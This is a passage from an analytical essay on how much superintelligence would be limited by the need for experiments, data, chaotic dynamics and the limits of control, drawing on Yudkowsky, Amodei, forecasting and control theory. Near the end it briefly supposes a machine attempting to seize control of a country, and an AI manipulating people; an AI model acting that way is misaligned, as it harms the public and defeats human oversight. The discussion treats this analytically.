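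### Getting more out of experiments

The most detailed answer to Kelly is the blog post *Think Twice* (2013). It begins with inventions that people could have made long before they did. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, yet the first one on record flew in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but nobody saw a cell through one until the seventeenth century.

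The balloon is the better example, since it takes little more than cloth and fire. Ancient glass was rarely clear enough for a good microscope, so the idea alone wouldn't have been enough. The post also mentions the Antikythera mechanism, a Greek astronomical calculator with about 30 bronze gears. Nothing rivaled it for some 1,400 years, though the post concedes that this may have been because no society was large and stable enough. These cases show that some discoveries require only that somebody think of them. We can't tell from them how many such discoveries remain, because we can recognize one only after somebody has made it.

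The post lists four ways to speed up experimentation: run each experiment faster, use less material, run many at once, and choose better ones. It describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 chemical compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. The author suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to find out, but gives no evidence for this ratio. The post also cites the Second World War, when radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers arrived within about six years. But engineers had been working on radar and jet engines before the war, and governments then spent enormous sums on all of these projects. The war is good evidence that money, urgency and clever people can together make research much faster, but it doesn't show how much of the speed came from cleverness.

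### How much an ideal reasoner could learn

Yudkowsky thinks that people badly underestimate how much a good reasoner could learn from a little data. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, the average IQ on Earth is 140 and one person in a thousand is as gifted as Einstein. One night, stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second, in a signal timed to reach Earth. The flickering stops after about a month and a half and doesn't resume for ten years. By then people have received half a megabyte of data, which is a single frame of a film of another universe. Nearly everyone works on it, and by the third frame physicists have a fairly good theory of how objects move in that universe. Humanity eventually learns that the senders are slow and not very bright, and acquires molecular machines in their world after half a billion years, which is three days for the senders.

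Yudkowsky says that even Einstein came nowhere near using what he saw efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple by webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It might still prefer Newton's theory, but it would be seriously considering Einstein's.

This claim rests on a theorem about how much a reasoner can learn from an observation. On average, one bit of data can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. Twenty bits could therefore single out one hypothesis among about a million, and half a megabyte could in principle distinguish among vastly more. To reach this limit, a reasoner would use Solomonoff induction, which considers every hypothesis that a computer program could express, gives simpler ones more weight, and updates them all with each new bit. As Yudkowsky says, this would take infinite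 computing power. A real superintelligence would fall somewhere between humans and the limit, but the theorem doesn't determine where.

The story also partly supports Kelly. After the first frame, the scientists think for ten years and are left with two theories. In one, the picture is a projection of five-dimensional objects. In the other, it shows a grid of cells changing according to a simple rule. The second frame arrives at one bit per second, and its first 128 bits are enough to discredit the theory about cells. About two minutes of new data settle a question that a planet full of Einsteins could not settle in ten years. Later, humanity reads the senders' physics papers and learns far more from their experiments than the senders had, but the senders had to do those experiments first.

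In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, the physicist who blogs as titotal (2023) examines the webcam claim in detail and agrees that a superintelligence would learn a great deal from the first few frames. If the apple turned slightly between frames, for example, the spots near its centre would shift more than those at its edges, and the machine could infer that the apple was a solid, three-dimensional object. But the frames soon become repetitive, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

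The camera also can't detect the effects that distinguish one theory of gravity from another. Newton's theory says that all masses attract each other, so two apples should drift together. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, the force is about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons, billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. In ten seconds it would move each apple about a millionth of a millimetre. (titotal's own figure is about a tenth of this, which seems to be a mistake, but a webcam could detect neither.) When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two objects in the eighteenth century, he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out draughts. The differences between Newton's theory and Einstein's are even harder to observe. Astronomers found them in the orbit of Mercury, which drifts by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than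 Newton's theory predicts, and in starlight that bends slightly as it passes the Sun.

Without such measurements, many other explanations fit the frames. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything. titotal illustrates the problem with a picture of an apple and one of grass, and later reveals that both are computer graphics made by software that contains neither Newton's law nor Einstein's.

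Several commenters reply that general relativity may be the simpler theory for a mind that finds curved geometry as natural as we find flat space. If so, the theory would start near the top of the list without any evidence from Mercury. titotal concedes that this is defensible for someone who knows what Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism, but three pictures contain none of that. Another commenter observes that the machine also has to infer that there is a camera, a planet and an apple, which takes far more information than the laws of physics do.

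titotal seems to be right about what the machine could know, and Yudkowsky may well be right about what it could imagine. A theory on a list of candidates is of little use to somebody who wants to build a satellite navigation system, which would give wrong positions if its designers had chosen Newton. A real AI, as titotal acknowledges, would begin with far more than three frames. It would have nearly everything that people have written down, including the results of millions of experiments. So the practical question is how much undiscovered knowledge those records already imply, and how many new experiments the rest would take.

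### Counting the experiments

Suppose a disease has 1,024 possible causes, all equally likely, and only one is the real cause. Finding it takes 10 bits of information, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. A yes-no test that never makes mistakes yields at most 1 bit. It yields the full bit when it splits the remaining causes in half, so ten such tests are enough to find the real cause.

Real tests make mistakes. If a test gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, and the true answer is "yes" with probability *p*, then the test yields on average

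*I* = H(*q*) − H(*e*)

bits, where *q* = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e* is the chance that the test comes out positive, and H(*x*) = −*x* log₂ *x* − (1 − *x*) log₂(1 − *x*). The term H(*e*) is what the errors cost. For a test that is wrong 10 percent of the time, it is 0.47, so even a perfect choice of question yields only 0.53 bits.

A less skilled experimenter chooses less informative tests. If each test separates about 4 percent of the remaining probability from the other 96 percent, it will nearly always give the expected result and yield only about 0.1 bit of information.

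| Kind of test | Bits per test | Tests needed for 10 bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never wrong, splits the causes evenly | 1 | 10 |
| Wrong 10% of the time, splits them evenly | 0.53 | 19 |
| Wrong 10% of the time, separates 4% from 96% | 0.1 | 100 |

Suppose each test takes a week and the experimenter runs them one after another. The less skilled experimenter then needs nearly two years and the perfect one 19 weeks. Better thinking cuts 100 tests to 19 and no further, so a mind a million times smarter than the perfect experimenter would also need 19 weeks. (Being nearly certain of the answer takes a few more tests.)

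This limit depends on what the experimenter already knows and on the kind of test. If old records, properly understood, ruled out all but 32 of the causes, only 5 bits would be missing, and 10 tests would be enough. If the test were wrong only 1 percent of the time, 11 tests would be enough for the original problem. A machine that could identify which of 1,024 genes had mutated would supply all 10 bits in one run. A superintelligence could look for all of these shortcuts, but it would have to build and test the new machine before using it.

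It could also save time by running the tests together. It can number the causes from 0 to 1,023 and write each number as ten binary digits. One test checks whether the first digit of the real cause's number is a 1, another checks the second digit, and so on. No test depends on the result of another, so a laboratory can run all ten in the same week. To guard against errors, it can run each test five times and accept the majority result. These 50 tests will identify the right cause about 92 percent of the time. A laboratory that can pay for 50 tests therefore finishes in a week, while one that pays for about 20 and chooses each based on the previous result takes about 20 weeks. But this works only if the experimenter can write down all of the questions in advance, and nobody can test drugs against a protein before finding out which protein is involved.

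### Amodei's estimate for biology

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei takes a position between Kelly's and Yudkowsky's. He imagines millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and rejects both the idea that they would transform the world in days and the idea that they would add very little. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and he thinks we should likewise ask what runs short when intelligence is plentiful.

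He lists five such limits: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the inherent unpredictability of some systems, constraints from human society, and the laws of physics. Kelly also names the first two, and Amodei uses the same example of particle physics. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better with today's data, though they might get a bigger accelerator built sooner. Unlike Kelly, he expects intelligence to find ways around many of the limits over time. For example, it might find ways for biologists to learn from experiments on cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals.

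For biology, Amodei guesses that such an AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He reasons that about one major discovery a year, usually a new technique for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of progress in the field. He thinks AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as often, because they seem to depend on talent. The same few people often make several of them, frequently with little money, and many could have been made years earlier. His main example is CRISPR, a gene-editing technique that uses part of the bacterial immune system. Biologists had known about that system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene editor.

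CRISPR supports his argument less than it first seems to. In the 1980s, biologists saw only an odd repeating pattern in bacterial DNA. They recognized pieces of viruses in it around 2005, once they had sequenced enough viruses to compare, and a 2007 experiment showed that it protects bacteria from infection. Researchers didn't find a crucial component of the gene editor until 2011. A brilliant mind would surely have shortened those 25 years, but it could not have skipped the sequencing and the experiments. The same people do make repeated discoveries, but perhaps partly because a first success brings funding and students.

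Amodei doesn't expect more because some experiments have to build on the results of earlier ones. He is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in ten years, but very skeptical of a hundred years in one. Both would be a hundred times the normal speed, but ten years leave time for more experiments in sequence. If an animal study takes a year, ten can be done in a row over ten years, with thousands of others running alongside. In one year there is time for only a single attempt, so everything would have to work the first time. Similarly, in the example of the 1,024 causes, extra money could buy more tests per week but could not make each test faster.

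His figures are guesses, as he says himself, and he runs a company that sells AI. Nobody has measured how many successive rounds of experiment a typical medical advance requires. His estimate looks reasonable if the number is about five, but if it is fifty and each round takes a year, even perfect scientists would need fifty years.

### Mathematics

If the need for experiments is what holds science back, AI should advance fastest in fields that don't need them. Mathematics is the clearest case, and it advanced very fast in 2026.

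In September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had settled a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the result is that the equations can sometimes "blow up", meaning that a quantity such as the fluid's speed becomes infinite. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems* (2026) reports the company's claim that 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. If they all worked throughout, that adds up to about a hundred years of thinking.

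In October OpenAI published 722 papers together, covering 372 groups of results. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the company withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. Later that month OpenAI said its model had solved part of another famous problem, which asks whether the Yang–Mills theory that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces is mathematically sound. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers.

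Mathematicians can take such claims seriously before anyone has understood them, because a program called Lean can check a proof step by step. But Lean confirms only that the proof establishes the statement entered into it, so mathematicians still have to check that this statement matches the original problem. In the Navier–Stokes case, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code does not correspond to the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still believes the code contains a solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs.

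The Yang–Mills proof is 1,147 pages long, and OpenAI has not released it. Five physicists chosen by the company checked that the code addressed the right question and said after about two weeks that they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying they "do not claim to fully understand" the proof. The second half of the problem, about the masses of the particles, remains open.

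Two Hindustan Times articles conflict about a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says specialists have certified the proof, while *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) says nobody outside the team has reported comparing the formal statement with the real conjecture. Both could be true if the specialists checked only that the code runs. The mathematician James Maynard put the chance that the proof is right at 98 or 99 percent. On the same day, Alpöge and a colleague also posted a new Navier–Stokes result about a fluid with no outside force acting on it. That result depends on a numerical certificate they had not yet released.

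Even if a few of these results turn out to be wrong, together they are strong evidence of high returns to intelligence where thought is the only input. Edward Witten, a physicist who helped write the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, told Mint that the proof builds on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s, and that ten people like Balaban would probably have finished it by the 1990s. More data would not have helped. Mathematicians had already checked trillions of cases of the Riemann hypothesis by computer without settling it, since a later case could always be an exception.

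The proofs have changed much less outside mathematics. Witten calls the Yang–Mills result an important milestone but doubts that it will affect how physicists work, because the theory's predictions already match their measurements very closely. The Navier–Stokes result doesn't mean that water can reach infinite speed, because the equations treat a fluid as perfectly smooth, whereas real water is made of molecules. People could only have learned about those molecules through observation.

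### Protein structures

Protein structure prediction is the best-known success of AI in biology, and it depended on experiments that other people had already done. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) describes a system that learned mostly from the Protein Data Bank, a public collection that opened in 1971 and by then held about 170,000 structures. Each came from laboratory work that often took months or years. AlphaFold also compares a protein with its relatives in other species. When two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded shape, so the system also uses evidence from hundreds of millions of years of mutation and natural selection.

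Scientists already knew the physical laws that make a protein fold. Amodei notes that they had spent decades on careful models based on that physics, and that AlphaFold did much better. This is evidence against the view that a superintelligence could deduce most things from basic laws, though a mind with far more computing power might have made the physical approach work. On the other hand, AlphaFold's developers didn't need a new experiment for each new protein. Once the system had learned from structures determined by experiment, it predicted the structures of more than 200 million other proteins. The data Kelly asks for may be expensive to collect at first but then help answer a very large number of questions.

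Most of biology has nothing like the Protein Data Bank. Amodei, who used to measure proteins in the laboratory, says biologists usually lack data that isolates one effect from the ten thousand other things happening at the same time. A superintelligence could design experiments to collect that data, but it would need people or robots to run them.

### Laboratories and drug trials

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether AI advice helps novices do laboratory work. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of standard tasks in molecular biology. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without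 it (6.6 percent). The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. For example, 69 percent of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, though chance could plausibly explain that difference. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.6.

So few people finished that the trial could not have detected a moderate benefit. It is also weak evidence about superhuman minds. The models were far from superhuman, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. More importantly, the trial measured how much advice helped novices, who had to know what to ask, understand the answer and carry it out themselves. A superintelligence could hire experienced technicians or control robots.

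Robots of this kind already exist. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected the model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and asked it to find a cheaper way of making a protein outside living cells. The model proposed mixtures of ingredients, the robots tested them, and the model received the results. Over six rounds the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures and reduced the cost by about 40 percent. Each round averaged about 6,000 tests, but the model had only five chances to use the results of one round to plan the next. The task suited this approach because the reactions were quick and the robots could easily measure the result. People still prepared the materials and looked after the equipment.

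Automation can also produce mistakes faster. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reported that a robotic laboratory in Berkeley had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) re-examined the results and concluded that none of the materials was new. Leeman and colleagues thought the software had misread the X-ray patterns used to identify the compounds.

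Drugs take longer to test, because they have to be tested in people. The most advanced drug for which AI chose both the target and the molecule is probably rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) describes a 12-week trial of it in 71 patients. By the end, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more on average than at the start, while those on a placebo had lost 20 millilitres. This is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 people, and the trial mainly tested safety. The company had selected the molecule in early 2021, after roughly a year and a half of work. By the time the paper was published, testing had taken more than twice as long as discovery, and larger trials were still to come.

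So far, AI seems to have helped more with making drugs safe than with making them effective. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had succeeded in the first phase of testing, which mainly tests safety. That is well above the usual rate. In the second phase, which looks for an effect on the disease, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is about average. The numbers are small, but the pattern is what Kelly would expect, because chemists have a great deal of data on what makes a molecule safe and easy to absorb, and much less on which change in the body will cure a disease.

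Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. This fits a common rule of thumb that a trial needs about 16/*d*² patients in each group to detect an effect reliably, where *d* is the average benefit divided by the natural variation between patients. With *d* = 0.2, a small effect, this is 400 patients per group, and with *d* = 0.8 it is only 25. A superintelligence that designed much better drugs could therefore test them on far fewer people, but it would still have to wait for the benefit to appear. This takes days or weeks for an infection, and Amodei thinks regulators could have approved the Covid vaccines in about two months instead of nine. The benefit of slowing ageing would take decades to show. Amodei expects AI-driven biology to double the human lifespan, but admits in a footnote that if this happened within ten years, people might not know it yet. To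 find out sooner, they would need a bodily measurement that reliably predicts how long a person will live.

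## How far the future can be predicted and steered

If doctors could calculate what a drug would do to a person over thirty years, they would not need a thirty-year trial. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined the most extreme case of such foresight, an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in the universe at one instant, and could analyse all this data. It would know both the past and the future with certainty.

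Laplace's intellect needs perfect knowledge of the laws of nature, perfect data and enormous powers of calculation. A superintelligence would calculate much better than people, but it would not automatically have the data. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that this alone limits what any mind can predict. They question the common assumption that almost every task has plenty of headroom, meaning a large gap between the best human performance and the best performance possible. A task can have little headroom because people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or because it is so hard that no mind could ever do it well. They think many forecasts are too hard for any mind because they concern chaotic systems.

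### The forecast horizon

In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially, so detailed forecasts fail after a limited time. Suppose a forecaster's picture of today's weather contains an error of size *e*, and the error doubles every *d* days. After *t* days it has grown to *e* × 2^(*t*/*d*). If the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some larger size *E*, then it is useful for

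*t* = *d* × log₂(*E*/*e*)

days. This is the forecast horizon. If the error doubles every two days, measuring the weather a thousand times more precisely adds 2 × log₂(1,000), or about 20 days. A further thousandfold improvement adds only another 20.

| Error doubles every | Days gained from 10 times better data | From 1,000 times better | From 1,000,000 times better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 3 | 10 | 20 |
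| 2 days | 7 | 20 | 40 |
| 5 days | 17 | 50 | 100 |

If a forecast's error doubles every two days, forecasting a year ahead would require a starting error about 10⁵⁵ times smaller than the error that makes the forecast useless. By comparison, the best atomic clocks are accurate to about one part in 10¹⁸. Heninger and Johnson add that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out perfect measurement, and that chaos can amplify uncertainty about atoms until it affects visible objects.

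A smarter forecaster could reduce *e* by inferring more about today's weather from the same measurements or by designing better instruments. It could also improve the equations, which add errors of their own. But each halving of the error adds only *d* days to the forecast, so the returns to intelligence are logarithmic. Heninger and Johnson note that short-range weather forecasts have improved roughly linearly over time. They guess that this is because computing power grew exponentially while the problem became exponentially harder.

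This limit applies to forecasts of details. A forecaster in January can't tell whether it will rain in London on the first of July, but can tell that July will probably be warmer. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable, and that a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed. They also point out that the statistics of some systems change unpredictably.

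### Lorenz's stronger limit

The formula assumes that tiny errors take as long to double as large ones. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that tiny errors in the atmosphere grow much faster. According to *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024), errors in the position and strength of a storm system double about every three days, errors in the clouds inside it double sooner, and errors in the small eddies inside each cloud double sooner still. Since the eddies affect the clouds and the clouds affect the storm, an error about an eddy eventually spoils the forecast of the storm.

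Palmer gives a simple example. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats the air in each box as uniform. Suppose it can forecast storms seven days ahead, and its owners buy a computer that can handle boxes half as wide. If errors at the newly visible scale grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only three and a half days. Halving the boxes again adds one and three-quarters. However many times they do this, the total never exceeds

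7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days.

The same thing follows from an equation for turbulence. In *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026), the growth rate of an error of size *δ* in a fluid's speed is about *ε*/*δ*², where *ε* is the rate at which energy passes from large eddies to small ones. The error therefore grows according to d*δ*/d*t* = *ε*/*δ*, and the horizon is

*t* = (*E*² − *e*²)/(2*ε*).

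If the starting error is a tenth of *E*, eliminating it extends the forecast by only about 1 percent. If errors instead had a fixed doubling time, eliminating the starting error would extend the forecast forever. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) shows more generally that the forecast horizon is strictly finite whenever the growth rate rises steeply enough as errors shrink.

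Laboratory evidence supports the idea that small errors in turbulence grow differently from large ones. *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) applies a method that Lorenz invented to a recording of a turbulent flow. The method finds pairs of moments when the flow was in nearly the same state and measures how quickly the two states diverged afterwards. The recording shows the different kinds of error growth that Lorenz expected.

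However, nobody has proved that the equations for real fluids have a finite prediction horizon. Palmer notes that the question is related to the famous Navier–Stokes problem, but an example of a fluid whose speed becomes infinite would not settle it for ordinary weather. Durran and Gingrich (2014) doubt that the smallest eddies are the usual cause of bad forecasts. In simulations of two winter storms, most of the starting error was in the largest weather patterns. If that is typical, measuring these patterns better could still improve forecasts considerably.

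### What machine-learned models have shown

Since about 2022, neural networks trained on past weather have matched or beaten the best physics-based models at forecasting up to two weeks ahead. Experts had argued on theoretical grounds that this was impossible. By one estimate, forecasting from past records alone would take 10³⁰ years of data, but the networks were trained on only about 40. That estimate was for a forecaster who searches the records for a day almost identical to today, whereas the networks learn general rules for how weather changes. The limit applied to one method, and people who propose a limit for all possible minds could be making a similar mistake.

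Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, tested whether any starting state would let GraphCast, a network built by Google DeepMind, forecast the weather of 2020 beyond the two-week limit. For each of 732 starting times, they ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated this hundreds of times. Every forecast improved greatly, and the error at ten days fell by 86 percent on average. In 61 cases they fitted the starting state to 32 days of weather, and those forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days by the usual standard. The adjustments were about the size of ordinary errors in weather data.

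Vonich and Hakim infer that the large patterns of the atmosphere are probably predictable for at least a month. But they could find these starting states only because they already knew how the weather turned out, and they say nobody knows how to find them in advance. They could adjust roughly ten million numbers for each forecast. They had to match far more numbers than that, but many of those were nearly redundant because successive weather maps are so similar. The adjustments may also have cancelled GraphCast's own mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to another network, Pangu-Weather, its four-day error fell by 21 percent, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast. Some of the improvement therefore came from better starting states, but most of it seems to have been specific to GraphCast.

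These networks also do not reproduce the rapid growth of tiny errors. Palmer describes a test in which Tobias Selz and George Craig made the starting errors a thousand times smaller. The errors grew slowly in the network. In physics-based models, errors that small grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two, which would eliminate much of the 20 days that the simple formula gives.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, think this happens because the training data leave out most of what is small or fast. A network therefore learns the average effect of small eddies on large weather patterns, but not how errors spread from one to the other. The researchers tested this explanation on an artificial system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. A network trained only on occasional snapshots of the slow variables forecast them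 well. A network of the same design trained on the complete data reproduced the rapid growth of errors, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

A similar pattern appears in four official versions of Pangu-Weather. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time was useful for 9.3 days, while the version that moves one hour at a time was useful for 2.0 days. This is weaker evidence than the artificial system that ignoring the right details can improve a forecast, because the hourly version takes 24 times as many steps and each step can add an error. A superintelligence might be exceptionally good at choosing which details to ignore, but those details would still exist in the real atmosphere.

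Vonich and Hakim cite simulations in which two nearly identical atmospheres stayed similar for about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Forecasts are now good for nine or ten days, so they could perhaps be extended by another week or two, or more if Vonich and Hakim are right about the large patterns. An extra week's warning of a hurricane would save many lives, but it would not change the hurricane's path.

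### Information and control

Moving a hurricane, or anything else, to a chosen state is a problem of control. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on it that holds for any controller, however intelligent. They measure a system's disorder by its entropy,

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the probability of each state the system could be in. The disease with 1,024 equally likely causes had 10 bits of entropy in this sense, and a system whose state is certain has none. Their result is

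ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + *I*.

ΔH_closed is the amount of disorder that a controller can remove if it observes the system before acting. ΔH_open is the most it could remove without observing the system, and *I* is the number of bits it learns from observing. Each bit learned therefore lets the controller remove at most one more bit of disorder than it could have removed without observing.

For example, suppose a hidden switch is equally likely to be on or off, so it has one bit of disorder. The controller wants it off, but has only a button that flips it. Pressing the button without looking leaves the switch equally likely to be on or off. If the controller looks first and presses the button only when the switch is on, the switch always ends up off, so one bit of information has removed one bit of disorder. If what the controller sees is wrong 10 percent of the time, the controller learns only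 0.53 bits. The switch then ends up off 90 percent of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits of disorder, the least the limit allows.

Now suppose there are a hundred such switches and the controller can see thirty. It can turn those thirty off, but the other seventy remain uncertain, and more thinking will not help unless the switches are connected. If they are, a smarter controller might work out the hidden ones from the visible ones.

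The controller can also get better tools. If each switch had a button that turned it off whatever its position, the controller could turn off all hundred without knowing which were on. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd explain that such an action sends many possible states to the same final state, so it removes disorder without any information. The limit is therefore much less restrictive for a mind that can build its own equipment.

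*Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) states the limit for a single action. A controller can remove more disorder by repeatedly observing and acting, but a chaotic system keeps producing it. Touchette and Lloyd show that if every available action leaves the system chaotic, the controller has to gather information at least as fast as the chaos creates uncertainty. An error that doubles every two days creates half a bit of uncertainty per day, which is very little for a single variable. But the atmosphere has an enormous number of variables, and many of them change within minutes.

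Removing disorder is also only part of control, because the controller needs enough force to move the system. For example, it can know exactly where a hurricane is and have nothing strong enough to push it.

### Steering without long forecasts

Controlling something requires predicting it only over the time between one correction and the next. A thermostat keeps a house at 20 degrees all winter without a weather forecast, because it measures the temperature and switches the heating on or off. A cyclist can't predict every gust of wind for the next hour, but can correct for each one as it comes with a small movement of the handlebars.

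Feedback can even take advantage of chaos. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how to steer a chaotic system with tiny pushes. Touchette and Lloyd apply the method to a simple equation that biologists use as a model of an animal population:

*x*ₙ₊₁ = *r* *x*ₙ (1 − *x*ₙ)

Here *x* is the size of the population as a fraction of its maximum, *n* is the year, and *r* depends on how fast the animals breed. When *r* is 3.9, the population jumps about chaotically. It would stay the same from year to year at one level, about 0.744, but any small deviation from this level nearly doubles each year.

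To hold the population there, a controller waits until the population comes close to that level, which usually takes dozens of years in this model. Then it changes *r* each year by about ten times the population's deviation from that level. If *x* is 0.750, for instance, the controller raises *r* from 3.9 to about 3.964, a change of less than 2 percent, and the next value is 0.743 instead of 0.731. The controller can hold the population steady for as long as it keeps making these corrections, even though it never forecasts more than a year ahead.

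The method needs accurate measurements, a good understanding of how the system behaves near the target, and a way to push the system. It is easiest when few variables matter, but engineers have made progress with more complicated systems. For example, *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) applies a related theory to turbulent fluid moving along a wall, using actions at the wall to oppose the fluid's motion and reduce drag.

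Weather control is much harder. The physicist Freeman Dyson recalled a talk around 1950 in which the mathematician John von Neumann said he expected people to predict the stable parts of the weather and control the unstable parts with small, well-placed pushes. The atmosphere's sensitivity to small pushes reduces the energy a controller needs, but the atmosphere is just as sensitive to disturbances the controller hasn't noticed. The controller would therefore need instruments and ways of pushing the air over a very large area.

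It is often easier to replace an unpredictable system with a predictable one than to control it. Farmers build greenhouses to keep tomatoes warm instead of trying to control the climate, and engineers dig canals where rivers keep changing course. Nobody could predict the paths of the vast numbers of electrons in a computer chip, but its designers designed it so that small disturbances die away before they can turn a 0 into a 1. In systems like these, errors shrink over time. A superintelligence could presumably design many more of them, but it would still have to get them built, and some systems, such as a whole country's climate, are too large to replace this way.

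People can also act well on uncertain forecasts. Palmer describes relief agencies that send food and medicine ahead of a storm once its probability passes a threshold they chose beforehand. If sending supplies early costs 1 million dollars and saves 5 million when the storm comes, it is worth doing whenever the chance of the storm is above 20 percent.

The blogger dr0l3 argues in *Intelligence Is Not Prediction* that most of the future comes about through trial and error. Governments try to predict the effects of a policy, but the policy changes the society they are predicting, and some well-argued increases in education spending have failed for reasons nobody had raised in the debate. Companies mostly pick a direction, see what happens and adjust. dr0l3 expects AI to make this process faster, but not to take over the choice of direction. The post gives no real evidence for that last claim,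 and a superintelligence could choose a direction and adjust it just as a company does.

Trial and error works only if the errors are survivable. A company can withdraw a failed product and try again next year. But if a machine tried to take control of a country and people noticed, they might switch it off, and it would learn nothing from the attempt. Plans like this depend on long forecasts of how people will behave.

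### Predicting people

Chaos may also limit how well people can be predicted. Heninger and Johnson say that single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, though nobody knows how much this affects what a whole brain does. If the effect is large, even a superintelligence would struggle to use manipulation to control a person precisely over the long term. Studies of forecasting provide more direct evidence about how predictable people are.

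*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, the best-known test of predicting ordinary lives. Researchers had followed several thousand American children, many of them born to unmarried parents, since their birth around 2000. The organizers gave 160 teams nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each family, covering birth to age nine, along with six outcomes at age fifteen for half of the families. The teams had to predict the same six outcomes for the other half, including the child's school grades and whether the family had faced eviction.

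The organizers scored the predictions on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average every time and 1 is perfect. The best predictions scored about 0.2 for school grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple statistical model that used only four pieces of information did almost as well, so the extra data and more sophisticated methods added very little.

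This leaves open whether anyone could have done better. The teams had only about two thousand families to learn from, and a survey leaves out most of what happens in a person's life. Ian Lundberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They found that some outcomes depended on events after the last survey, and others on things the survey had never measured. A superintelligence would also have lacked this information if it had only the same data, but it would have had some of it if it could read the families' messages.

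Studies of forecasting in world politics have found similar results, with clearer evidence about the forecasters. In 1988 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political experts to forecast events up to five years ahead, and they often did little better than chance. Mellers, Stone and colleagues studied 743 volunteers in a later tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, and reported the results in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015). Over two years the volunteers forecast 199 events, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date. The questions stayed open for 109 days on average.

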